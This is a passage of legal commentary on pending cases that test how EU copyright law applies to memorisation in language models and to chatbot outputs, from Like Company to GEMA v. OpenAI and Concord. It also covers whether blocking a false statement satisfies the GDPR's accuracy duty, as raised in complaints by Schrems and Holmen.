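The Court of Justice could settle part of the European disagreement in Like Company, but perhaps not the part about memorisation. When the Munich court decided against OpenAI, it expected this Hungarian case to clarify how EU copyright law applies to language models. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar has since advised the judges to reject the two questions about training as hypothetical, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He adds that developers may, as a rule, train on protected works under the text and data mining exception, but he describes some of his views on these questions as provisional. If the judges follow his advice, their ruling would clarify how far chatbot providers are responsible for outputs but leave open whether a memorised song is a copy.

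The appeal in GEMA v. OpenAI raises that second question, and MME (2026) notes that the case could also reach the Court of Justice. If the higher courts agree with the first ruling, a filter will not be sufficient for any model that has memorised protected works without permission. If they find that the weights contain no copy, or that the exception covers any copy they do contain, the dispute will move to the outputs, where a filter can prevent the breach. In the United States, a ruling on the motions in Concord could similarly decide whether the company or the user is responsible when a chatbot reproduces lyrics.

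For personal data, the complaints by Max Schrems and Arve Hjalmar Holmen could have a similar effect. Ireland's regulator has to consider whether a company meets its duty of accuracy by blocking a false statement that its model can still produce. If the regulator decides that blocking is not enough, companies will need a way to correct the model, which OpenAI said it lacked in Schrems's case.
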